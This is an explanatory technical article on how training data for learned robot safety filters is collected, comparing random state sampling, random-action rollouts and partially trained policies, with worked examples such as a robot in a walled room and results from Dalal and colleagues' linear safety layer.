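# Collecting training data for learned safety layers: random sampling and rollouts from partially trained policies

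## What is a learned safety layer, and what data does it need?

A learned safety layer, also called a safety filter, is a model that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The layer checks every action before the machine carries it out. It lets harmless actions through unchanged and corrects or replaces those it predicts will cause damage. The controller can be a neural network or a person. Researchers have used such layers with robot arms, walking robots and human drivers on a race track.

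A learned safety layer is built from records of what a machine did and what happened next, rather than from equations that an engineer worked out by hand. Its mistakes tend to occur in situations those records don't cover, so the collection method matters because it determines which dangers the records include. The easiest method is to have the machine act at random, or to place a simulated machine in random situations. Another is to run a partially trained controller, which can do some of the job but still fails often.

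### A robot in a walled room

For example, a small wheeled robot must move around a square room, two metres on a side, without touching the walls. The numbers below come from a simulated car used as a test case in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), though that car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle of the floor.

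The robot's state is whatever one needs to know to predict its motion: here its position (x, y) and its heading θ. Its speed is fixed at 1 metre per second. Twenty times a second it takes an action a, which is a turning rate: 1.25 radians per second to the left, the same to the right, or zero. The next state follows from

x′ = x + 0.05 cos θ, y′ = y + 0.05 sin θ, θ′ = θ + 0.05 a.

In one step, then, the robot rolls 5 centimetres and turns by at most 3.6 degrees.

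A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The task policy performs the robot's task, such as driving to a charging dock. A rollout, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions recorded while running a policy from some starting state. The behaviour policy is whatever controlled the robot during data collection, and it may be nothing like the task policy. The safety signal is the distance to the nearest wall. The constraint is that this distance stays above zero, and a violation is a step on which it doesn't.

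At this speed the tightest turn has a radius of 80 centimetres. A robot facing a wall squarely from 70 centimetres away has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states that are themselves failures, from a safe set, which contains states from which the robot can avoid failure indefinitely. The states between the two sets are not failures yet, but failure is unavoidable from them. In the walled room, these states form a strip 80 centimetres deep for a robot heading straight at the wall, and the strip narrows to nothing for a robot driving parallel to it.

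### Where the layer sits

At each step, the task policy receives the state and proposes an action. The safety layer receives the state and the proposed action, then sends an action to the motors. Hsu and colleagues divide the layer into a monitor, which rates the proposed action; an intervention scheme, which changes it if necessary; and a fallback policy, which is designed only to keep the system safe.

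Suppose the robot is 84 centimetres from the wall, facing it, and the task policy proposes to go straight on. The robot won't hit the wall on this step or the next ten, but one more step straight ahead would leave only 79 centimetres, which is too little room to turn. A good safety layer therefore overrides the policy now, about sixteen steps before the robot would hit the wall, and steers hard to one side.

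Safety layers differ in what they do after rejecting a proposed action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes action replacement, where the fallback takes over, from action projection, where the layer looks for an acceptable action as close as possible to the proposed one. Some layers do both. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to look for a nearby action that its learned model certifies as safe, and uses the fallback only if it finds none.

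A separate safety filter leaves the trained task policy unchanged. The alternative is to train the policy itself to be careful by penalising accidents in its reward. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a study of a robot hand that turns objects over in its grip, reports that the right size for a penalty on dropping the object is hard to find. Each new attempt means retraining the policy, which takes 28 to 30 hours per object and 42 for a wineglass.

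### What the layer learns

The simplest model to learn predicts how an action affects the safety signal one step later. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an early safety layer built on a model of this kind that is linear in the action. Training such a model requires rows of state, action and next state. The actions can come from any source, and the rows don't need to form long rollouts.

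The actions do need to vary within each kind of state. Suppose every record from near the left wall shows the robot moving away from it. A model fitted to that log has no data on driving forward there, which is the action the safety layer will have to check. Dalal and colleagues found a related problem. When they drew one random action per episode and held it throughout, the model fitted its data better than when they drew a new action at every step, but it made a worse safety layer. Low prediction error on the training log is therefore weak evidence that the log was a good one.

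One-step models also miss effects that take more than one step to appear, and the robot in the room is an extreme case. In the update equations above, steering changes θ immediately but doesn't affect x and y until the following step. The predicted distance to the wall one step ahead is therefore the same for all three actions, and no amount of data will make that prediction useful for choosing among them. This problem disappears if the robot sets its velocity directly. Dalal and colleagues limited their claims to physical systems in which actions take effect quickly, and they left a margin in front of each wall to allow for momentum.

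A safety critic estimates the probability of a later violation, given the current state and proposed action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020), for example, hands control to a recovery policy whenever that estimate passes a threshold. The critic needs rollouts that continue to their outcome, with a flag on every step to mark whether a violation occurred. Training uses single transitions (state, action, next state, flag) and passes risk backwards, so the step into the wall gets a high value, then the step that led to it, and so on. If the last sixteen steps of every crash were deleted from the log, there would be no risk to pass back, and the critic would assign the same low risk to states where a crash was already unavoidable as to the middle of the room.

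If the flag is a plain yes or no, a critic can learn about danger only from failures, as Hsu and colleagues point out, and it learns slowly because failures are sparse. Their review also covers critics that train on a continuous quantity such as distance, so they can learn from near misses too. These critics come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes how close a system must come to failure even if it does its best from now on. A probability of violation instead depends on who drives afterwards. For example, being 90 centimetres from the wall is safe for a good driver but unsafe for a robot that steers at random. Because a reachability value assumes the best possible driver, the data need to show what good evasive actions would do, or at least support a model that can predict this.

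The remaining option is to learn the boundary with a classifier that sorts states into safe and unsafe. What the classifier learns depends on how the labels are defined. In *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) label a state as safe if a given corrective controller can bring the system back from it in simulation. Their labels therefore account for the lost strip in front of the wall. Nakamura and colleagues label an observation as unsafe only if the failure has already happened, and use a reachability computation to work out which earlier states were lost.

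In both cases the classifier needs examples of both classes. Nakamura and colleagues train theirs to minimize the average penalty over safe examples plus the average penalty over failures. Without any failures in the data, the second term disappears, and a classifier that labels everything safe scores perfectly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes up for the missing failures by inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations and using it to label newly sampled trajectories, so the unsafe labels are guesses about what the experts were avoiding.

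Having both classes isn't enough if all the examples are easy. Data from a robot in the centre of the room or pressed against the wall does little to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Two head-on approaches on opposite sides of that boundary, one at 79 centimetres from the wall and one at 84, narrow its position to within 5 centimetres. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) focuses on trajectories that barely avoid a violation, because these are the informative ones and uniform sampling seldom produces them. The method computes them by starting from points where the motion just grazes the constraint and integrating backwards in time. This requires equations for the dynamics, which many robots working from camera images don't have.

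### Two ways to be wrong

A safety layer can pass a dangerous action (a wrong pass) or block a harmless one (a wrong block). These terms are clearer than "false positive", which papers use for both errors. Zhou and colleagues use it for a wrong pass, because "safe" is their classifier's positive answer. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses it for a false alarm, because its detector is built to find problems.

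When the safety layer wrongly passes an action, the harm depends on the violation that follows. Hsu and colleagues think rare failures may be tolerable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they are not tolerable for a car on a public road, and a statistical assessment can miss such rare events.

When a safety layer blocks a safe action, the robot performs its task less well. Hsu and colleagues recall the "freezing robot" of early work on navigation among people, and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not confirm that any merge was safe. A robot can have a perfect safety record without doing its task. If the task policy is still learning while the layer is on, wrongly blocked actions can also make that policy worse. Zhou and colleagues found that their most cautious training data restricted the learner so much that it ended with a poorer policy.

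With the learned function fixed, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. A tighter threshold blocks more unsafe actions, but also more safe ones. Reducing both errors at once takes a better function, which usually means better data. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives some evidence of how much the function's quality matters. It compared two filters on simulated navigation tasks. One checked each action by simulating ahead and was valid by construction. The task policy trained behind it had no violations, and its return was at least as high as that of the unfiltered baselines. The other filter relied on an approximate learned value, and it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

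### Random states and random actions

"Random data" can mean two quite different procedures, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In random state sampling, the collector draws states uniformly from the whole state space and places a simulated system in each one. For the robot in the room, that means a random x, a random y and a random heading. This requires a simulator that can start from any state. With a real car, somebody would have to drive it into each state, such as sideways at the edge of a track at racing speed. Arbitrary states can also be a problem in learned simulators. Nakamura and colleagues train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show next, and warn that an arbitrary internal state of that network may not correspond to any observation it has processed. They start their simulated runs from recorded observations instead.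 A sampled state also has no outcome attached, so the collector still has to simulate what follows or apply a known rule to label it.

Collecting random-action data requires no such simulator. The robot starts from whatever state it is in and takes a uniformly random action at each step, while a logger records the result. This also works on real hardware if collisions are acceptable.

The two procedures can also be combined, which is one source of the confusion. Dalal and colleagues started their agent at a uniformly random location and then had it take random actions. Much of the variety in the agent's locations came from the random starts, while the random actions provided the variety in what it did there.

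Random state sampling wastes effort on situations that never arise. Zhou and colleagues studied a three-link pendulum balanced upright and found regions of its state space that it cannot enter, such as a large lean one way combined with a fast swing the other way. Uniform sampling samples those regions as densely as any other.

Random actions have the opposite fault. They produce only states the system can reach, but most of those states lie close to the start. When Zhou and colleagues drove the pendulum at random from upright, the recorded states bunched around upright. In the walled room, a sustained hard turn rotates the robot 90 degrees in about 25 steps. If the robot instead picks left, right or straight at random at every step, the turns mostly cancel, and after 25 steps its heading has typically changed by about 15 degrees. The chance of 25 hard lefts in a row is roughly one in 850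 billion, so the log contains practically no examples of the sustained turn that saves the robot from the wall.

Whether the absence of long evasive turns is a problem depends on what the layer learns. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 2,000 random-action trajectories, then searched for evasive turns inside it. The model only has to predict the effect of each small turn, because the search combines them into longer ones. A critic that learned its probabilities directly from the outcomes of those trajectories would have no examples of a robot escaping with a long turn.

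### Coverage is relative to use

It is tempting to judge a dataset by how much of the state space it fills. Zhou and colleagues give a reason not to, in the form of a bound on the classifier's error. Let D be the distribution of states the real system visits while the layer is running, and Dₙ the distribution of states in the training data, which they take from an approximate model of the system. Then

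error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½ d(D, Dₙ) + labelling mismatch.

The term d measures the difference between the two distributions that classifiers of the kind being trained can detect. The mismatch term accounts for states on which the approximate model and the real system disagree about what is safe, and no choice of samples can change it. The collector controls the other terms. A classifier can be nearly perfect on a million uniformly drawn states, but the bound will still guarantee little if the real system spends its time in a small region that those states barely cover. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large d does not prove that the layer will fail, but it does mean that good results on the training distribution are not enough to show that the layer will work.

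Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions the layer will have to evaluate, so a log that covers one robot's work may not cover another's. Hsu and colleagues borrow the term "operational design domain" from the car industry for the conditions in which a system is supposed to function safely. Defining that domain is a sensible first step, but two task policies can still visit very different states within it.

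Seo and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car with two forbidden regions, using data in which the car never entered one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. A filter that relies on such a prediction will allow the action. More data of the same kind would not have filled the gap, because it would still have contained no examples of the car entering that region.

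How well a learned safety filter works depends on the task policy, because the filter's errors are smallest where its training data are densest, and the policy determines where the robot goes. This limits one attraction of safety filters, which is their independence from the task. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter depends only on the system and on what counts as failure, so it can be used with any task policy.

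The training data needs to cover a range of actions as well as states. The robot-hand study trained its filter on actions proposed by a fully trained task policy, which would have been very similar from one run to the next. To give the filter a wider range of actions to correct, the study added random noise to each proposed action during training, with a new noise level for every episode.

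## How did the first safety layers learn from random actions?

Dalal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Technion in Israel, had in mind machines such as data-centre cooling units, whose temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. Operators of such plants often keep logs but can rarely give a mathematical description of the policy behind them, because the controller was a person or a complicated piece of software. Existing methods for learning safely from old data needed that description, whereas a model that predicts only one step ahead does not. To demonstrate this, Dalal and colleagues trained their safety layer on actions drawn uniformly at random.

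### The linear model and the correction

Let c(s) be the safety signal in state s, arranged so that larger values are worse, and let C be its limit. For a ball in a room whose right-hand wall is at 1, c can be the ball's position along that axis, and a limit of C = 0.9 leaves some room to stop. The model predicts the next value of the signal as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Here g(s) has one number for each component of the action, which gives how much the signal rises per unit of that component. A neural network with ten hidden neurons computes g(s) from the state. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in complicated ways, but it is always linear in the action.

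Dalal and colleagues train one such network per constraint. They choose its weights to minimise

Σ (c(s′) − c(s) − g(s)·a)²,

where the sum runs over all recorded transitions. Each term is the squared error in the predicted change of the signal. The sum contains no label of "safe" or "unsafe", so every recorded step is informative, including the many on which nothing went wrong.

Using a linear model also reduces the data needed. If the action has two components, two records from the same state are enough to determine both numbers in g, as long as their actions aren't parallel. The model can then predict the result of any other action in that state. Dalal and colleagues first tried a general network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It turned unsafe actions into safe ones, but each correction required a gradient-descent search, which was slow, sensitive to step size and could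 stop at a poor solution.

With the linear model, the correction takes three lines of code. Let μ be the action that the task policy proposes. The layer looks for the action closest to μ that keeps the predicted signal within its limit, which means minimising ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g·a ≤ C. The cheapest way to lower the predicted signal is to move the action directly against g, so the answer has the form a* = μ − λg. Setting the predicted signal equal to C then gives the multiplier:

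λ = max(0, (c(s) + g·μ − C) / (g·g)).

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. If there is none, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.90, g = (0.1, 0), and the policy proposes the action (1, 0), which is full speed towards the wall. The model predicts 0.95, an overshoot of 0.05. Since g·g = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The layer subtracts 5 × (0.1, 0) = (0.5, 0) from the proposed action and sends the result, (0.5, 0), to the motors, which should bring the ball to 0.90. If the policy had proposed (0.3, 1) instead, the model would have predicted 0.88 and the layer would have left the action unchanged.

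The same example shows how errors in g affect the layer. If the network had underestimated the action's effect and learned g = (0.05, 0), half the true value, the layer would have predicted 0.90 and wrongly passed the original action, and the ball would have ended up at 0.95. If the network had overestimated the effect and learned (0.2, 0), the layer would have cut the action more than necessary, to 0.25, and the ball would have stopped at 0.875, short of where it could safely go.

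The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time. With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies the largest. Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption suits navigation because only one obstacle is the nearest, and they report no trouble in corners. In a rough trial on their simplest task, they also merged two walls into one constraint by using the smaller of the two distances, and got similar results.

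### A thousand random episodes

For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions from random starting points. An episode ended when time ran out or the agent violated a constraint. Ending an episode at a violation imitates industrial practice, where a cautious backup controller takes over when an alarm goes off. As a result, the log contains nothing about what happens beyond the limit. This does little harm here because the model only needs to predict how actions change the signal within the limit.

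They fitted the model once, before reinforcement learning began, and then froze it. Training it further on data collected during reinforcement learning brought no benefit, since the frozen model already prevented every violation they counted. More data can help when a filter starts out too restrictive. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains its model on data from the filtered policy so that the filter can allow more actions.

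The experiments used four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, a ball on a line or in a cube follows a target that jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The policy sets the ball's velocity directly. The walls are at 0 and 1, and the layer starts correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the two Spaceship tasks, the policy controls thrusters instead, so the ship has momentum. Spaceship-Corridor has two parallel walls one unit apart, and Spaceship-Arena has four walls in a diamond. The ship earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and the layer keeps a margin of 0.05 from each wall. Touching a wall ends the episode in every task.

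The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy always outputs the same action for a given state. Dalal and colleagues ran it alone, with the safety layer, and with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent comes too close to a wall. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and used the best one for each task. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

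With the safety layer, no episode ended in a violation in any of the 10 random seeds on any of the four tasks. With reward shaping, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation at every width, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. An agent that learns from penalties has to hit the wall often enough to learn to avoid it.

The layer also sped up learning. DDPG alone reached a reasonable score in Ball-1D, but only its better runs did so in Ball-3D. DDPG with the layer learned faster and scored highest on both. On the Spaceship tasks, it was the only version that learned to reach the target, and adding reward shaping gave worse results than DDPG alone. Part of this gap arises because every collision sends the ship back to its starting area, so DDPG alone seldom reaches the target by chance, whereas a ship that never crashes can keep moving until it does. The layer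 might help less on a task without such restarts.

In a video by Dalal and colleagues, the ship turns redder as the multiplier grows. The red becomes rarer during training because the policy learns to make the evasive moves itself. *CALOS* (2026) trained quadrotor policies with a different safety layer and tested them with the layer off. On one test path, their mean horizontal error was 0.062 to 0.067 metres, compared with 0.157 metres for an ordinary policy. These figures measure tracking accuracy, not violations.

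### Why one action per episode made a worse layer

Dalal and colleagues got a lower prediction error but a worse safety layer when they held one random action for a whole episode. They conclude that exploratory data matters more than low prediction error, but they don't explain why. The algebra of least squares suggests two possible explanations.

The first is that held actions can leave part of g undetermined. Among records from roughly the same state, the best g solves

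(Σ a aᵀ) g = Σ a (c(s′) − c(s)).

When both components of each action are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each record adds, on average, one third of the identity matrix to the matrix on the left, so the equation has a single solution. If every action recorded near the wall were instead (0.6, 0.8), each record would add the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), whose determinant is zero. The matrix on the left would then be singular, and the data would determine how the signal responds to actions along that one direction but not to steering perpendicular to it.

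With a true g of (0.1, 0), the signal rises by 0.06 on each of these steps. The model can fit this exactly with either g = (0.1, 0) or g = (0, 0.075), since 0.8 × 0.075 is also 0.06. The second answer is unsafe for the ball at 0.85. When the policy proposes (1, 0), the model predicts no change, so the layer passes the action and the ball moves to 0.95. Test data from more held-action episodes would not reveal the error.

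Holding the action makes this more likely because the state in these tasks includes velocity. The ball's velocity soon matches the held action, so records with the same velocity tend to have the same action. A neural network generalises across neighbouring states, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The second explanation is momentum. The linear model has no term for movement that continues without thrust, so when a is zero it predicts that the signal will stay where it is. Suppose a spaceship is drifting towards a wall fast enough to raise the signal by 0.04 per step, and full thrust adds or removes only 0.01. With random thrusts of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, the recorded changes are 0.05 and 0.03. The best fit is g = 0.01, the true effect of the thruster, but every prediction is off by 0.04 because the model leaves out the drift.

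In held-action episodes, a ship moving fast towards a wall is usually doing so because its thrust has pointed that way. The records show a thrust of +1 and a change of 0.05. The best fit is g = 0.05, which has no error but makes the thruster look five times as powerful as it is. If the ship is 0.02 past its limit with its engines idle, a layer using this model brakes at 40 percent of full power. Using the model with the larger error, the layer calculates that it needs twice the available power, so the ship brakes as hard as it can. Random actions work because they are unrelated to the drift, so the drift averages out of the estimate.

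This complicates the claim that the method works whatever policy produced the log. The method needs no mathematical description of that policy, but it depends on how the policy acted. A log from a skilled operator who always brakes near the limit would have the same two faults as the held actions. Dalal and colleagues tested random actions rather than operators' logs, and they leave other kinds of pre-training data to future work.

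### Three agents that must not collide

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to three agents that move in two dimensions towards separate targets and must not hit one another. Each agent controls its own acceleration. The training data again came from random starting states and random actions, and the model again used a separate network for each constraint, with ten hidden neurons. There are six constraints, because each agent has two others to avoid.

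The assumption that only one constraint is active at a time fails here, because if agent A is too close to agent B, then B is also too close to A, and both constraints are active. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore replaced the closed-form correction with a numerical solver that handles all six constraints at once and adjusts the actions of all three agents together.

The solver sometimes finds no solution, for example when two agents are heading for each other so fast that no available acceleration keeps them apart on the next step. The "hard" version of the layer can't intervene in these cases. The "soft" version allows each constraint to be violated by an amount ε, but adds 1,000 times the total of these amounts to the quantity the solver minimises. If the penalty is large enough, both versions choose the same action whenever a safe one exists. When none exists, the soft version still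 returns a correction that keeps the predicted violation small.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained each version for 8,000 episodes with 10 random seeds. Under normal conditions, neither version of the layer had any collisions in training or testing. They then made the problem harder in two separate experiments, one where episodes could begin in unsafe positions and another where a random disturbance moved the agents after every step. The table gives averages over runs.

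| Condition | Safety layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | None | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94.5 |
| Unsafe starts | Hard | 27,210 | 137 | −84.1 |
| Unsafe starts | Soft | 3,977 | 53 | −136.4 |
| Disturbance | None | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92.0 |
| Disturbance | Hard | 112,190 | 678 | −89.7 |
| Disturbance | Soft | 3,899 | 41 | −86.5 |

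Under disturbance, the hard layer prevented 42 percent of the training collisions, while the soft layer prevented 98 percent. Both used the same kind of model trained on the same kind of random data, so most of the hard layer's failures came from the solver rather than from gaps in the data. The solver found no solution at least once in 56.7 percent of episodes under disturbance and in 20.9 percent of episodes with unsafe starts.

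Even so, 3,899 collisions in 8,000 episodes is about one every two episodes, compared with none under normal conditions. Some of these were probably unavoidable, especially for agents that started too close together. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the layer doesn't impair the agents' ability to reach their targets. The rewards support this under disturbance, but with unsafe starts, agents with the soft layer earned less than agents with no layer, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

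### When random data were enough

These tasks had small state spaces. The state consists of three numbers in Ball-1D, nine in Ball-3D and four in the Spaceship tasks. The three-agent task uses thirty, but the twelve that give positions and velocities are enough to describe the motion. A thousand random episodes can cover state spaces this small reasonably well, though the number of samples needed grows steeply with each added dimension.

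The simulators also allowed random resets, so the data came from all over the room, but an operator can't repeatedly reset a working data centre to arbitrary temperatures.

The safety signals changed smoothly, and later tests show that the layers depend on this. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kind of layer on six tasks, including driving, robot-arm and quadrotor tasks, but replaced the continuous signal with a flag that was 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. After training, policies with the layer still violated the constraint on between 2.6 percent of steps (driving) and 18.8 percent (the quadrotor). Without any safety mechanism, the same learner violated it on 3.8 and 48.4 percent of steps in those two tasks. On a navigation task, the layer barely lowered the rate, from 5.4 to 5.2 percent.

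Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and a correction that looks only one step ahead. The flag probably contributed too. It stays at 0 until a violation happens, so most records show no change in the signal whatever the agent does, and a model trained on them can learn little about how to adjust the agent's actions. The paper's results are weaker evidence about random data, because the software trains the linear model alongside the policy, on the policy's own data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *SafeRL-Kit* that they did this because they were worried about distribution shift.

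The consequences of an action also had to show up quickly. The Ball tasks meet this condition almost perfectly, because the policy sets the velocity. The Spaceship tasks meet it only with a margin in front of each wall. A fixed margin works only up to a certain speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review that ran the method on a simulated robot, found that it performed as well as an ordinary policy with far fewer violations, but only after careful tuning of this margin.

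*safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated benchmarks, provided a second independent test. As in the original method, the layer was trained first and then frozen. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the layer ended up with about as few violations as controllers that started with a rough physical model, but it needed far more data. In a harder test, a quadrotor had to follow a path that ran outside the permitted area, and the policy with the safety layer struggled to balance following the path against staying within bounds.

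None of these experiments guarantees safety. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, points out that a guarantee would hold only if the learned model matched the real system exactly. The original experiments recorded zero constraint violations, but only in four simulated tasks.

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) still used a version of the linear model in *CAPSULE*, applying it to three simulated running robots with speed limits. Their version includes the drift term that the original lacked, so it can predict motion that continues without any action. The safety layer also adds a margin for the model's uncertainty. They trained the model on a million transitions before reinforcement learning began, then kept it fixed because they expected that changing it during learning would make the policy unstable. The layer led to fewer violations than three competing methods on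 all three robots, but didn't eliminate them. The method can use data from rollouts or demonstrations if they cover enough of the state space.

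## Where does random sampling fail to cover an environment?

In environments larger than the Ball and Spaceship tasks, random data leave gaps, and the gaps differ for random states and random actions.

### Too many states to sample

If we divide the range of each state variable into ten bins, a system with d variables has 10ᵈ cells. The robot in the walled room has three variables, so it has 1,000 cells. Six variables give a million cells, and the twelve positions and velocities of the three-agent task give a trillion.

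Covering N cells takes more than N uniform draws, because many draws land in cells that already have a sample. After N draws, about 37 percent of the cells are still empty. When k cells remain empty, a draw fills one of them with probability k/N, so the next success takes N/k draws on average. Adding up these waits, from k = N down to k = 1, gives

N (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N ln N.

That is about 14 million draws for six variables and about 28 trillion for twelve. A simulator that labelled a million states per second would need more than ten months for the twelve-variable case.

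These counts overstate the problem when the safety signal changes smoothly, because a neural network can estimate what happens in one cell from its neighbours. They matter more when only a small region is dangerous. If a car spins only when each of six variables falls within a particular tenth of its range, 100,000 uniform samples have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one spin.

### States that never occur

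Some uniformly drawn states are impossible, like the combinations of lean and swing that Zhou and colleagues found their pendulum could not enter. When the state is a camera image, nearly all uniformly drawn states are impossible, because random pixel values produce static. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Skew-Fit* that sampling uniformly from valid images would require knowing every image the robot's camera could produce, which isn't known when the robot starts exploring.

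*Efficient Self-Supervised Data Collection for Offline Robot Learning* (Endrawis, Leibovich et al., 2021) describes a toy task in which a white object sits on a black background in an image of 84 by 84 pixels. The object can be in 84 × 84 positions and 12 orientations, which makes 84,672 states, but there are about 10²¹²⁴ possible images even if every pixel must be pure black or pure white. A simulator can avoid sampling from all those images by sampling a position and an angle and then rendering the image, but a real robot with only a camera can't.

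In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) treat unreachable states formally for systems with a finite number of states. They call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy can reach it at that step with probability at least δ, and their method ignores the rest. In their five-state example, no policy can reach one state, and the best policy for reaching another succeeds once in a million attempts.

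Such states hardly affect the average reward, so ignoring them does little harm when the aim is a high average. Ignoring them is riskier for a safety layer that will run on many machines, because a fleet that completes a million episodes a day could encounter a one-in-a-million state daily.

### Random actions stay near the start

Suppose a robot on a line moves one unit left or right with equal probability at every step. Its position after n steps is a sum of n terms, each +1 or −1. Squaring that sum gives n terms equal to 1, plus cross terms that average to zero, so the mean squared distance from the start is n and the typical distance is √n. Getting L units away therefore takes about L² steps. For example, the robot needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 units away, while a robot heading straight there needs 100.

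Longer episodes cover distant states better than a larger number of short ones. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the robot typically ends 10 units from its starting point, and it ends 50 or more units away in about one episode in two million.

Endrawis and colleagues reached this limit in their toy task. The object starts each episode in the centre of the image and, at each of 250 steps, moves by one pixel or turns by 30 degrees. Only two of its six actions move it sideways, so random actions typically shift it sideways by √(250/3), or about 9 pixels, over an episode, while the edge is 42 pixels away. Endrawis and colleagues found that the number of different states visited by random exploration levelled off, and concluded that collecting more random data would not have helped.

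Random sampling wastes some of its steps by returning to states it has already visited. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found this happening repeatedly in the random action sequences from planning problems that it used to train language models, so it excluded any action that led back to a visited state. This requires predicting where an action leads before taking it and recognising states that have already been visited. Recognising them is harder with a robot's sensor readings, which never repeat exactly.

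Random actions need far more than L² steps to cross a corridor of L cells when a mistake undoes earlier progress. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) uses a chain of states to show that random exploration can be inefficient even when there is a short route between any two states. In a corridor 20 cells long, where one action moves the robot forward and the other moves it back, random actions reach the far end in about 400 steps. If the second action instead sends the robot back to the entrance, the robot needs 20 forward moves in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

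### Combination locks

An agent that chooses at random among 4 actions will perform a specific sequence of 10 about once in 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) tries. Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces to Koenig and Simmons. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version with two actions, in which the agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly at every step of the episode. The chance of doing so at random shrinks exponentially with the episode's length.

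The version of the lock in *PC-PG* (2020) is closer to a safety problem, because 9 of the 10 actions at each step lead to a dead state from which the agent can't recover. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the lock only when it was two steps long.

Some dangers may arise only after a sequence of actions that random sampling rarely completes. For example, a kitchen robot can spill a pan of hot oil only after it has found the handle, gripped it and lifted the pan. Random arm movements will almost never get that far, so the log contains no spills. A trained task policy may lift pans often, but a safety layer trained on the random log has no data for estimating how fast the arm can safely swing a full one.

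### Episodes that end early

Random actions also cut episodes short. If they make a walking robot fall with probability 0.05 at each step, and a fall ends the episode, only 0.6 percent of episodes (0.95¹⁰⁰) last 100 steps. The average episode lasts 20 steps, and half end within 14. A thousand episodes would give about 20,000 steps and nearly 1,000 falls, but only about six episodes would reach step 100.

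Such a log contains many falls, but nearly all of them happen soon after the start. If the robot always starts standing, the log will have many examples of it losing its balance while standing and very few of it tripping at full stride. A safety critic trained on this log could predict falls from standing well and still be useless once the task policy has learned to walk. Continuing to record after each fall would mostly add data on a robot lying on the floor.

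### How much the gaps matter in practice

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) measured the effect in DOOM, a first-person shooting game. It compared two neural networks that predict what the player will see next. One learned from recordings of uniformly random actions, and the other from recordings of an agent trained to play by reinforcement learning. The paper tested both on data from human players and scored them by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 3 means about half the squared error.

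When predicting a single frame, the two networks scored nearly the same, with 24.4 for the one trained on random data and 25.1 for the one trained on agent data. After three seconds of building on their own predictions, they scored 16.8 and 19.0. The paper also sorted 456 test examples by their distance from the game's starting position, again scoring the frame after three seconds.

| Distance from start | Examples | Random data | Agent data |
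|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 112 | 20.20 | 20.94 |
| Medium | 112 | 16.50 | 20.21 |
| Far | 232 | 15.39 | 17.51 |

Near the start of the game, training on data from random actions worked almost as well as training on data from the agent. At medium distance, the network trained on random actions had about 2.3 times the squared error of the one trained on the agent's data. Both networks did worse far from the start, and even the fully trained agent never explored the whole game, according to the paper. The test measured picture quality rather than safety, but a safety layer that relies on such predictions would inherit their errors.

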